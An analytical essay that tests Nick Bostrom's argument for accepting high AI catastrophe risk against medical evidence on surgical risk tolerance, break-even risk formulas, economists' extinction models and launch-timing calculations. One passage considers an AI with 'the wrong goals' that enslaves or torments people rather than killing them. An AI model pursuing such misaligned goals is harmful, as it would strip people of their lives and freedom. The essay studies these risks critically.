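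The registry also helps doctors decide where to operate. Fromson's *Death rate for torn aorta drops* reports cardiologist Kim Eagle's estimate that about 5% of patients die at the most experienced centres, while 20% or more may die at a hospital that rarely does the operation. Transferring a patient takes four to six hours. Even at the death rate of patients managed without surgery, about 0.5% an hour, no more than 3% would die during the transfer. Eagle concludes that the better surgery outweighs this risk. Doctors can make this calculation because they have measured the hourly risk of waiting and the difference in skill between hospitals.

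### Patients judged too ill for surgery

Surgeons also turn patients away. In severe aortic stenosis, the valve between the heart and the aorta stiffens and narrows until the heart has trouble pumping blood through it. For a long time, the usual treatment was open-heart surgery to replace the valve, which many elderly patients could not have survived. American surgeons estimate a patient's risk with a calculator based on records of earlier operations.

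The *2020 ACC/AHA Guideline for the Management of Patients With Valvular Heart Disease*, by Catherine Otto and colleagues, defines low risk for this operation as a predicted death rate below 3% and high risk as one above 8%. Risk is "prohibitive" if the patient has a more than 50% chance of dying or having major complications within a year. Surgeons may also judge the risk prohibitive if at least three organ systems are failing in ways that a new valve will not improve, or if there is a severe anatomical obstacle, such as an aorta too calcified to clamp safely. The 50% threshold includes major complications as well as deaths, so the highest death rate that surgeons will accept for this operation is lower than it may first appear.

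In 2002 the French cardiologist Alain Cribier tried another approach on a 57-year-old man in heart failure whom surgeons had declined to treat. Cribier folded a replacement valve into a thin tube, threaded it through a blood vessel to the heart and expanded it inside the old valve. The new valve worked, but the man died of other complications about four months later.

Martin Leon and colleagues then tested the method in the PARTNER trial, reported in *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (2010). They enrolled 358 patients, with an average age of 83, whom surgeons considered at least 50% likely to die or suffer serious, irreversible harm within 30 days of open surgery. Half received the new valve and half received standard care, which often included stretching the old valve with a balloon. After 30 days, the patients with new valves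 had had more major strokes than the others, and more of them had died (5.0% compared with 2.8%). After a year, 30.7% of the patients with new valves had died, compared with 50.7% of the others, so for every five patients who received the valve, about one was alive who would otherwise have died.

Doctors later offered the procedure to healthier people, and the death rate they would tolerate fell. When Michael Mack and colleagues tested it in low-risk patients in 2019, only about 1% of those who had open surgery died in the first month. Doctors would not have accepted a new method that killed 5% of such patients, but only 0.4% of those who received the catheter valve died. By then cardiologists had better valves and years of practice on patients with no other option. The guideline still recommends palliative care for people who would probably die within a year even with a new valve, because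 the procedure can do little for them.

### Bypass surgery

Bostrom chose coronary bypass surgery as his example, which researchers have studied unusually well. When fatty deposits narrow the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood, patients may suffer chest pain (angina) and are at risk of a heart attack. Surgeons route blood past the blockage using a vein from the leg or an artery from the chest wall. They began doing this in the 1960s, but it took some thirty years to show that the operation prolonged life, according to the surgeon Ohno (2021) in *The magnitude of the survival benefit of internal thoracic artery grafting*.

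The evidence came from *Effect of coronary artery bypass graft surgery on survival* (Yusuf, Zucker and colleagues, 1994), which pooled the records of individual patients from seven randomised trials. Between 1972 and 1984, doctors assigned 1,324 patients to have bypass surgery at once and 1,325 to start with drugs. All had stable heart disease, and none had symptoms severe enough to require surgery for relief. Their average age was 51, and nearly 99% were men (Yusuf, Zucker and Chalmers, 1994, *Ten-year results of the randomized control trials of coronary artery bypass graft*).

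After five years, 10.2% of the surgical group had died, compared with 15.8% of the group that began with drugs. After ten years the figures were 26.4% and 30.5%. Patients in the drug group could still have surgery if they got worse, and 41% did so within ten years. The trials therefore compared operating now with operating later if necessary, and probably understate the benefit of bypass surgery over never operating.

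Of the patients who had surgery at once, 3.2% died within 30 days. The survivors then died at a lower rate than patients on drugs, so the surgical group's survival rate eventually overtook the drug group's. If deaths after the first month came at a steady rate in each group, this happened a little under two years after the trials began. According to Ohno, the surgical group's lead was greatest at about seven years and had disappeared by twelve. Vein grafts tend to clog with time, and one large series found only 57% still open after ten years.

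Immediate surgery added an average of 4.3 months of life over ten years for everyone in the trials, according to a summary of American guidelines in AAFP's *ACC/AHA Revise Guidelines for Coronary Bypass Surgery*. TheNNT's *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery (Heart Bypass) for Preventing Death* points out that patients killed by the operation lose far more time than a typical survivor gains. The death rates at five, seven and ten years imply that patients who started with drugs lived for an average of roughly 8.4 of the ten years. Operative deaths at 3.2% would then have shortened average survival in the surgical group by about three months, a loss already subtracted from the 4.3-month gain. On the same figures, an operative death rate of about 7% would have eliminated the ten-year gain.

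Some patients benefited much more than others. Yusuf and colleagues sorted them by how likely they were to die without surgery, and estimated the change in survival over ten years:

| Risk without surgery | Change in survival with immediate surgery |
|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 months shorter |
| Moderate | 5.0 months longer |
| High | 8.8 months longer |

Each estimate is imprecise, but the upward trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Surgery helped most when the blockage was in the left main artery, which supplies most of the heart's main pumping chamber. Nearly half of these patients die within three years if treated only with drugs, according to *Coronary artery bypass grafting versus stent implantation*. In one of the seven trials, however, low-risk patients did slightly worse with surgery throughout follow-up, as *Eleven-year survival in the Veterans Administration randomized trial of coronary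 bypass surgery* shows.

*Changing efficacy of coronary revascularization* compared patients treated between 1969 and 1984 and found that the survival advantage of surgery rose with the estimated risk of the operation. Features that make surgery more dangerous, such as a weak heart and several blocked arteries, increase the danger of going without it even more.

Bypass surgery has since become safer. In the United States, roughly 2% of patients now die during or soon after the operation, a figure that includes people older and sicker than those in the early trials. Among the selected patients in FAME 3, a trial published in 2022, 0.3% died within 30 days.

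Drug treatment has improved too, and doctors now disagree about how many patients surgery saves. Many cardiologists argue that the old trials are out of date because they came before statins, which lower cholesterol, and stents, which hold narrowed arteries open. Surgeons reply that bypasses have also improved, since most now include an artery from the chest wall, which stays open far longer than a vein. The more recent STICH trial supports the surgeons for patients with very weak hearts. According to Ohno, the difference in deaths after five years could have been due to chance, but after ten years 58.9% of patients assigned to bypass surgery had died, compared with 66.1% of those assigned to drugs.

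The case for bypass surgery has weakened for many other patients. In 2021 American guideline writers downgraded it for prolonging life in people with three diseased arteries and normal heart function. Cleveland Clinic's *The case against downgrading CABG recommendations for patients with severe three-vessel disease* recounts surgeons' objections. They complain in part that newer studies combine bypass surgery with another treatment. The *Official Scientific Statement from the Brazilian Society of Cardiovascular Surgery* cites a pooled analysis of 14 trials that found no clear reduction in deaths from procedures to restore blood flow, but only about 15% of the patients had received a bypass. Both sides accept that the operation has to be judged against current drugs and stents, and that a survival benefit measured in the 1970s may no longer hold.

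Bostrom's patient is much sicker than the people in the bypass surgery trials. The patient has several months to live without surgery, whereas 84% of the trial participants who started on drugs were alive five years later. The elderly people in the PARTNER trial are a closer match, since half of those given standard care died within a year. Bypass surgery is a good example of accepting some immediate danger for later benefit, but in the trials that justified it, the operative risk was about 3% and the average gain was a few months of life.

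### Deaths with and without treatment

The table lists the main figures. The comparisons for PARTNER and bypass surgery come from randomised trials and are much more reliable than the others.

| Patients and treatment | Early or treatment-related deaths | All deaths with treatment | Outcome without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced solid cancers, phase 1 drugs, 2000–19 | 0.7% | 8.0% during the trial | No untreated group; most patients have no standard option left |
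| Mostly blood cancers, donor transplant, 2013–17 | 11% in 200 days | 39% in 3 years | No untreated group; in leukaemia, relapse risk of 35% to over 90% on chemotherapy alone |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia after failed chemotherapy, donor transplant | 29% in 5 years | 70% in 5 years | Few long-term survivors |
| Torn aorta, emergency surgery | 18% in hospital | 18% in hospital | 57% died in hospital, but these patients were older and sicker |
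| Inoperable aortic stenosis, catheter valve | 5.0% in 30 days | 30.7% in 1 year | 50.7% died in 1 year on standard care |
| Stable coronary disease, immediate bypass, 1972–84 | 3.2% in 30 days | 10.2% in 5 years; 26.4% in 10 | 15.8% died in 5 years and 30.5% in 10, with surgery later if needed |

Doctors accept the highest death rates, roughly 20–40%, when the patient will probably die soon without treatment and has a real prospect of living much longer with it. The first condition is not enough by itself. Participants in phase 1 trials are very ill, but the drugs are unproven and usually do not work, so investigators keep the risk of a fatal reaction below 1%. Doctors also accept less risk as the alternative gets better. Cornelissen's scale for leukaemia accounts for this, and the argument over bypass surgery depends on how good the alternative is.

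Humanity as a whole is not very ill, judged by how urgently it needs treatment. On Bostrom's figures, an average person's risk of dying is about 0.8% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the heart patients who began with drugs. Those patients would have gained nothing over ten years from an operation that killed 7% of them. The case for accepting a much higher P(doom) therefore has to rest on the size of the promised benefit, a life expectancy of some 1,400 years, rather than on how soon people will otherwise die. No patient has ever been offered a benefit that large, so we cannot use medical practice to determine how much risk it would be worth.

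The figures in the table also took many patients to establish, and the earliest patients had none to guide them. In 1957 E. Donnall Thomas and colleagues described six people given bone marrow infusions after radiation or chemotherapy, all of whom died within months. Doctors do sometimes take risks that nobody can measure, and a defender of the analogy could fairly cite those first transplants. But Thomas was treating a handful of people who were already dying, and other doctors could still study what had gone wrong before they tried again.

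## How large a risk of death a longer life can justify

Health economists have a method for calculating how much risk of death a benefit would justify, even a benefit that no doctor has ever offered. Bostrom's central calculation is a simple version of this method.

### The standard gamble and the break-even risk

In a *standard gamble*, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living the rest of their life in a particular state of health, such as having severe arthritis. A treatment would either restore full health or kill them immediately and painlessly. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the person has no preference between taking the treatment and refusing it. If the highest risk of death they would accept is 10%, they value life with arthritis at 0.9, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Researchers use these values to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs),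 so ten years with arthritis would count as nine QALYs.

An interviewer could ask the same question about length of life. Suppose a patient can expect L₀ more years without treatment and L₁ years if the treatment succeeds, but will die immediately if it fails. If x is the chance of failure, accepting the treatment gives the patient an average of (1 − x) × L₁ years. That is better than refusing when

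(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀/L₁.

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*. Below it, treatment raises the patient's life expectancy, and above it, treatment lowers it.

In the early bypass trials, for example, L₀ was about 8.4 of the next ten years, and the trial figures imply that L₁ was about 9.05 for patients who survived the operation. According to the formula, surgery would have gained patients no extra time on average if the operation had killed 7% of them.

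It gives a much higher figure for a patient like the one in Bostrom's analogy. With six months to live and the prospect of ten years after successful surgery, the patient breaks even at a 95% risk of death. Even in desperate cases, doctors accept only 20–40%. Part of the gap arises because treatments can fail without killing the patient. A leukaemia patient may survive a transplant and then relapse, so the true L₁ is shorter than it looks. Patients and doctors also care about more than the average number of years.

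Bostrom's 97% threshold for superintelligence is 1 − 40/1,400, where 40 is the years of life expected without superintelligence and 1,400 is the years expected if people survive its arrival. He also considers a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years because ageing somehow remains untreated. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The first result hardly depends on the exact figure of 1,400, which Bostrom told a LessWrong commenter he had picked "somewhat arbitrarily". A life expectancy of 400 years would give a threshold of 90%, and one of 4,000 years would give 99%. The threshold is very high for any very long life because even a small chance of so many years raises the average. Suppose 25 people each took a separate bet with a 96% risk of death. On average, 24 would die at once and one would live for 1,400 years. Although only one person would gain,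 the average for the group would be 56 years, compared with 40 if they had all refused.

### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Bostrom knows that few people would choose by counting years in this way, and he makes three adjustments.

The first is *discounting*, which gives less weight to years that are further away. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life that begins 23 years from now counts half as much as one that begins today, and one that begins a century from now counts only 5% as much. The discount represents impatience alone, because Bostrom counts the chance of dying before then separately. Some philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year merely because it comes later, but health agencies routinely discount future benefits. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence normally uses a rate of 3.5%.

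Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, so a person whose yearly death rate is m has a life expectancy of 1/m, and 40 years corresponds to a rate of 1/40, or 0.025. With a discount rate of r, the expected number of discounted years is 1/(m + r). Without superintelligence that is 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years. After a successful launch it is 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years. With discounting, a life 35 times as long is worth less than twice as much, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Extending life further would barely raise the break-even risk, since even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, which gives a break-even risk of 45%.

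The second adjustment is for quality of life. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, its 32.6 discounted years count as 65.1, and the break-even risk rises to 72%.

The third adjustment is for *risk aversion*. Someone who already expects a long life may care less about ten extra years than someone who expects a short one. To represent this, Bostrom raises the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to a power below one. Health economists typically estimate this power at 0.65 to 0.85, and his middle case uses 0.74 (a risk aversion of 0.26). The break-even risk becomes 1 − (18.2/65.1)^0.74, or 61%.

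Bostrom doesn't give the last three thresholds, but his appendix tables list the best launch date for seven starting levels of risk. When safety research makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, so each entry is either to launch at once or never to launch. The calculated thresholds all fall between the highest listed risk at which launching at once is best and the lowest at which never launching is best.

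| Assumptions, each added to those above | Value of life without launch | Value of life after success | Break-even risk | Entries in Bostrom's tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years counted equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | Launch at 95%, never at 99% |
| 3% discount rate | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | Launch at 20%, never at 50% |
| Later life twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% | Launch at 50%, never at 80% |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 18.2 | 65.1 | 61% | Launch at 50%, never at 80% |

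If safety research is making progress, it may be better to wait even when the risk is already below the threshold.

Discounting matters much more than risk aversion in these calculations. With risk aversion of 0.26 as the only adjustment, the threshold is still 93%, whereas discounting alone puts it at 61% at a rate of 1.5% and 32% at a rate of 5%. The threshold also depends heavily on age. At a 3% discount rate, with no other adjustment, it is 34% for someone who expects to live another 60 years and 78% for someone who expects to live another nine.

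Risk aversion has a small effect partly because Bostrom assumes so little of it. He observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and that many would still refuse if he added an extra year or $10,000 to the prize. A person with a risk aversion of 0.26 would also refuse the coin toss, but would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double the discounted value of their remaining life, which most people would surely find reckless.

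Readers can use the same bet to find their own threshold. Someone who would accept no more than a 10% risk of death to double the value of their remaining life has a risk aversion of about 0.85. If the rest of the table's last row stays the same, their break-even risk for superintelligence is 18%. At a risk aversion of 1 or more, this kind of formula treats immediate death as infinitely bad, so the person would refuse any risk.

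Bostrom has reason to prefer his figure to a guess because it is based on studies. Some of the risk aversion measured in those studies may have been impatience. If so, he has counted impatience twice, which makes his case look weaker. But participants compared imaginary lives of ordinary length, and people facing a real chance of death may choose differently.

### What patients choose

Surgeons once recommended operating on lung cancer mainly because more patients were alive five years after surgery than after radiotherapy. Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker questioned this in *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (1978). They asked 14 lung cancer patients questions similar to a standard gamble to measure their attitudes to risk. Many were so unwilling to risk dying soon that radiotherapy would have suited them better, even though it gave them a lower chance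 of surviving five years. A patient may reasonably care most about the next year or two. The sample was tiny, but these were real patients with a disease for which doctors offered a risky operation.

McNeil, Pauker and two other colleagues then found that the description of the risk affects the choice (*On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, 1982). They asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 424 doctors and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some of the participants received these figures:

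| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths, with ten patients dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiotherapy. Amos Tversky, one of the researchers, later reported with Daniel Kahneman that 18% of people chose radiotherapy when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. The difference in wording affected doctors as much as it affected other people.

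Surgery was also more popular when the researchers described the results as life expectancy than when they gave the chance of being alive at different times. Bostrom describes his results as life expectancy too. In his middle case, a launch would break even at a P(doom) of 61%. A person would then have a 39% chance of being alive the next year with a launch, compared with about 99% without one. On his assumed death rates, launching would make that person less likely to be alive at every point in the next 39 years. If P(doom) were 20%, the disadvantage would last about nine years. In the bypass trials, the patients who had surgery at once caught up in less than two years.

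Serious illness can make people much more willing to accept a harsh treatment. In *Attitudes to Chemotherapy* (1990), Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people with and without cancer what chance of a cure would make an intensive course of chemotherapy with severe side effects worthwhile. About half of the patients with newly diagnosed cancer would have accepted it for a 1% chance. People of similar age and background without cancer typically wanted a chance of about 50%.

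This result supports Bostrom's argument in one respect, since healthy people who reject a gamble may be poor judges of what they would want if they were dying. But most people alive today are more like Slevin's healthy group than his patients, because they know they will die eventually but have not had a diagnosis that makes death feel close. The treatment in the survey also carried a risk mainly of misery rather than immediate death, so the patients' answers don't show how much risk of death they would have accepted.

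Surveys of *maximum acceptable risk* address that question more directly. F. Reed Johnson and colleagues asked 651 people with multiple sclerosis to choose between imaginary drugs with different benefits and risks (*Multiple Sclerosis Patients' Benefit-Risk Preferences*, 2009). To cut their relapses from four to one and delay worsening disability from three years to five, they would have accepted a yearly risk of up to 0.38% of death or severe disability from PML, the brain infection linked to natalizumab. The limit was similar for fatal liver failure (0.39%) and slightly higher for fatal leukaemia (0.48%).

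Actual treatment decisions involve risks of a similar size. The natalizumab patients most likely to develop PML faced a risk of roughly 0.55% a year, somewhat above the limit in Johnson's survey. The survey shows that patients who are willing to risk death can still set a low limit when the benefit is modest. This is compatible with Bostrom's arithmetic, which assumes a benefit of centuries of life rather than the few better years in the survey.

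Bostrom cites a study of people near the end of life. In *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked 414 patients how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. Patients who were still alive a year later had become even less willing to trade time for health.

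Bostrom uses these answers to argue that old people value staying alive more than younger people suppose. But the answers also cast doubt on his assumption that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which makes a year of present life worth only six months of it. Tsevat's patients, many of them very ill, on average valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. At a 3% discount rate, replacing Bostrom's ratio with theirs lowers the break-even risk from 72% to about 55%. He could reply that superintelligence would bring far more than good health, including wealth and new abilities, and nobody has measured how much people would value those.

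### Economists' models of extinction risk

Economists have asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth, and some of their answers are far lower than Bostrom's.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year it runs (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2024). Society can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times a person's annual consumption. Continuing to run the AI is worthwhile while that multiple is below ten, because a 10% rise in consumption then outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything.

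The ratio rises as people get richer, because each extra purchase matters less to them and they enjoy their lives more. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold and society has run a 33% risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%.

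In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) treat the choice more like a single operation. In their model, advanced AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 1.75% a year to a much higher rate. They calculate the highest risk of extinction that a well-meaning planner would accept on everyone's behalf. If AI raises growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3%, that risk depends almost entirely on risk aversion.

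| Risk aversion over consumption | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The text of the paper also gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but that is a slip. The probability in the table is 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1, which they say most studies of individuals support. Above 1, the tolerable risk falls sharply because consumption can bring only a limited amount of satisfaction, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today already consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. At a risk aversion of 1.5, they therefore already have 99.5% of the satisfaction that consumption could ever give them. Unlimited wealth could add only the last 0.5%, so it cannot justify more than a tiny chance of losing what they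 already have.

The tolerable risk depends heavily on the assumption about survival needs. If people today consumed only 100 times what they need to survive, the same formulas would give a tolerable risk of about 6% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and 0.5% at a risk aversion of 2. These risks are still low, but many times higher than the published figures. Growiec and Prettner also note that economists normally use this kind of formula to study how people spread their spending over time, and warn that applying it to extinction is "uncharted territory".

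Another case is an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after a delay. With the same growth and discount rates, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept this if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. Discounting has the strange effect of making the planner willing to trade away the lives of everyone in the distant future for enough prosperity beforehand.

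Bostrom is counting a different benefit, longer life, so none of this refutes him. In the models above, AI makes people richer but does not make them live longer. People can get tired of buying things, but an extra year of healthy life gives them more time to enjoy everything else. As Bostrom notes, Jones found that society could tolerate far more risk if AI also reduced death rates. For the same reason, a person can consistently have a risk aversion of 1.5 over consumption and 0.26 over years of life.

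The comparison shows that the case for accepting a large risk depends heavily on life extension. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but doubts that it will do much about ageing should accept only a small risk, unless they value extra consumption unusually highly.

### Outcomes worse than death

The break-even formula has two outcomes, a long life and immediate death. One commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post objected that a failed launch could instead leave large numbers of people in "inescapable servitude", for example if a few powerful people used the AI to dominate everyone else. Another commenter answered that nobody would need human servants once machines did every job better. The first replied that the motive would be the pleasure of dominating others.

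Health economists assign values below zero to health states worse than death. In 1997, Paul Dolan analysed interviews with about 3,000 members of the British public and estimated the value of the worst state on a widely used health questionnaire at −0.59.

The same approach works for superintelligence. Let y be the chance of an outcome worse than death, and let W be the number of good years that would be needed to make up for it. Launching raises expected value when

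x + y × (1 + W/L₁) < 1 − L₀/L₁.

If the bad outcome is as bad as success is good, W equals L₁ and each percentage point of y lowers the acceptable risk of immediate death by two points. If it is ten times as bad, each point of y lowers that risk by eleven points. With a 3% discount rate and doubled quality, a 6.5% chance of that outcome would then reduce the acceptable risk of immediate death from 72% to about zero.

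Bostrom, by contrast, points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of building one could be above 97%, and "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions. That follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living. If some of them would be better off dead, their survival could make the gamble worse. Growiec and Prettner also leave out this possibility, since they give extinction a value of zero and allow no outcome a lower value.

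One LessWrong reader suggested that Bostrom had set fates worse than death aside with the other arcane considerations. Another replied that such fates are "hardly arcane" because they "occur every day", and that a technology able to rebuild the human body could also be used to torment it. The first point could also support Bostrom's case. If people already suffer such fates, a successful superintelligence might rescue them, and their present suffering lowers the value of refusing to launch. No one in the discussion estimated how likely rescue or torment was, and without such estimates readers cannot use the formula to determine whether the gamble is worthwhile.

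### People who do not want a very long life

The calculation also assumes that people want the extra centuries and that everyone would get them. Another LessWrong commenter wrote that society doesn't prioritize extreme longevity, and asked Bostrom which of his models applied to someone who hardly valued it.

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 2,000 American adults, 56% said they would not have treatment to slow ageing and live to at least 120, and 38% said they would (*Living to 120 and Beyond*, 2013). The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Bostrom's average person is about 33 and can expect to reach 73. If that person wanted to live to 90 and placed no value on years after that, success would be worth 57 more years, compared with 40 without taking the risk. The gamble would then break even at a 30% risk of death, before any discounting.

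Bostrom discusses a similar view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. He accepts that it would justify waiting significantly longer before a launch. Young people would be risking the normal lifespan they still hoped for, while old people would have little to gain. Most of the remaining benefit would come from a better life. If everyone had the same 40 years but enjoyed them twice as much, the break-even risk would be 50%.

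He rejects the view because he thinks people who hold it are picturing old age as it is now, with its pain, loneliness and failing health. They might answer differently if they could stay young alongside their friends and family. This is a reasonable doubt about the Pew survey, and Tsevat's patients partly support it, because they wanted to go on living in conditions that younger people might dread. But they were thinking about the next twelve months, and a person can want another year at every age without placing much value today on being alive in the year 3000.

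One commenter told Bostrom that many religious and conservative people might find a society of ageless humans almost as repellent as extinction. For them, some of what the formula counts as success would be a loss. A healthy person who didn't want to live a thousand years could presumably decline further treatment, so the offer of a long life need not harm them, but they would find it harder to decline the risk of dying at launch.

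### Whether a break-even risk is acceptable

A commenter compared Bostrom's 97% figure to a deal that would kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that his simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy goes up as long as the risk is below that level. It "is not meant to show" that such a risk is acceptable, he wrote, and saying so could be highly misleading. He told another commenter that he made the point about life expectancy because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite.

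Bostrom's paper is less careful. In the PDF, both tables of thresholds have titles beginning "Acceptable AI-risk", and he writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The later models, which include discounting and risk aversion, come closer to supporting that claim than the simple model does. But a patient can have good reason to refuse a treatment that would raise their life expectancy, as McNeil and her colleagues found with lung cancer.

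The narrower claim is still somewhat persuasive. Bostrom begins his paper by citing critics who consider it wildly irresponsible to expose humanity to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, a fairly cautious person, who would risk no more than a 10% chance of death to double the value of their remaining life, has a break-even risk of 18%. Such a person could rationally take a one-in-ten risk if they care only about their own future and believe the promised benefits are real.

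## Whether to operate now or wait for a safer operation

Even when an operation is worth the risk today, waiting may be better if the operation becomes safer or the disease progresses slowly. Surgeons have tested whether waiting is better for small abdominal aortic aneurysms, a common condition.

### Small aneurysms and the 5.5 cm rule

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the aorta where it runs through the belly. It usually causes no symptoms, but if it bursts, the patient often bleeds to death. Surgeons can prevent this by replacing the weak section with a fabric tube. Larger aneurysms burst more often, so the debate over whether to operate right away or wait was about small ones.

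In the UK Small Aneurysm Trial, doctors randomly assigned 1,090 patients aged 60 to 76, with aneurysms 4.0–5.5 cm wide, to early surgery or regular ultrasound scans. They recommended surgery to patients in the scan group if the aneurysm grew beyond 5.5 cm. *Mortality results for randomised controlled trial of early elective surgery* (UK Small Aneurysm Trial Participants, 1998) reports that 5.8% of the early-surgery group died within 30 days of the operation. Survival was therefore lower in that group at first, but it did not differ significantly between the groups at two, four or six years.

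Frank Lederle and colleagues ran a similar American trial, ADAM, and reported it in *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2002). They excluded patients for whom surgery was especially dangerous, and scanned the surveillance group every six months. Only about 2.7% of the immediate-repair group died from the operation, but operating early still did not improve survival. After an average of 4.9 years, 25.1% of the immediate-repair group and 21.5% of the surveillance group had died (*Vascular viewpoint*, 2002), a difference that could have been due to chance. Aneurysms burst in only 0.6% of the surveillance group each year, and seven patients died as a result, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Aneurysm Detection and Management Veterans Affairs Cooperative Study* (2010).

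Early surgery failed to save lives because patients faced its risk at once, while the risk from the disease was low and doctors could monitor it. *The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* recounts how the two trials established 5.5 cm as the usual threshold for open surgery. Neither trial assigned patients with larger aneurysms to surgery or waiting, so the evidence that waiting is safe below the threshold is stronger than the evidence that surgery helps above it.

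About 62% of the surveillance group in each trial eventually had surgery. After eight years, the British researchers found a small advantage for early surgery. Average survival was 6.7 years with early surgery and 6.5 with surveillance, according to Vascular News' *No life years gained from early surgery*. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that more of the early-surgery patients had given up smoking, Zepf reports in *Tips from Other Journals*, though one of the researchers called such explanations "pure speculation".

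Meanwhile, surgeons developed a safer operation, passing the replacement tube up through an artery in the groin. NEJM Clinician describes a trial that compared this operation with waiting in 728 patients with aneurysms of 4–5 cm. Over an average of 20 months, two patients in each group had a rupture or died from their aneurysm. So even the safer operation had no visible advantage over waiting, although the follow-up was short.

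Waiting also works outside trials if doctors monitor the patient. Of 18,652 men with small or medium aneurysms in an English screening programme, 980 died under surveillance, but only 29 of those deaths were known to be from a rupture (*Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance*). The American College of Cardiology cautions that the ADAM results may not apply where doctors monitor patients less carefully.

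### Bostrom's timing model

Aneurysm surgeons wait until the disease becomes dangerous enough to justify the operation. In Bostrom's model the danger of the disease stays the same, and people wait for the operation to become safer.

The model has four inputs. The first two are yearly death rates, m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch, which correspond to Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years of life. The third is p₀, the probability that an immediate launch would kill everyone. The fourth is r, the continuous rate at which safety research lowers that risk, so the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105.

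The average number of years people can expect, if the launch comes after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest at

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

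If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Then p₀(m₀ + r) is 0.0261 and m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243. Their ratio is 1.074, whose natural logarithm is 0.071. Dividing that by 0.105, the continuous annual rate at which the risk falls, gives a best delay of about eight months. The risk at launch is still about 19%.

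The delay is short because the gains and losses from waiting almost cancel out from the start. At first, the risk falls by about 2.1 percentage points a year. In the same year, 2.5% of people die of other causes, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people lose a very long life by waiting. Later, the risk falls by fewer points each year, and the people who die waiting miss a launch that was more likely to succeed.

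The formula amounts to a fixed threshold. In this example, people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%, and each year of research brings the risk closer to that level. This answers a commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post, who worried that people might never launch because they would repeat the calculation each year and always find that they should wait a little longer.

The launch date matters less in the model than the formula suggests. Life expectancy is 1,120 years with an immediate launch, and waiting eight months raises it by only about ten months. Waiting five years would lower it by about 2%, to 1,094 years, and cut the risk at launch to 12%. Anyone with a further reason for caution, such as concern for future generations, could therefore wait several years with little loss of life expectancy for people now alive.

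### Fast and slow safety research

The best delay depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls. The table shows Bostrom's delays for an initial risk of 50%, along with the risks at launch, which follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 50% |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
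| 99% | 12 months | 0.5% |

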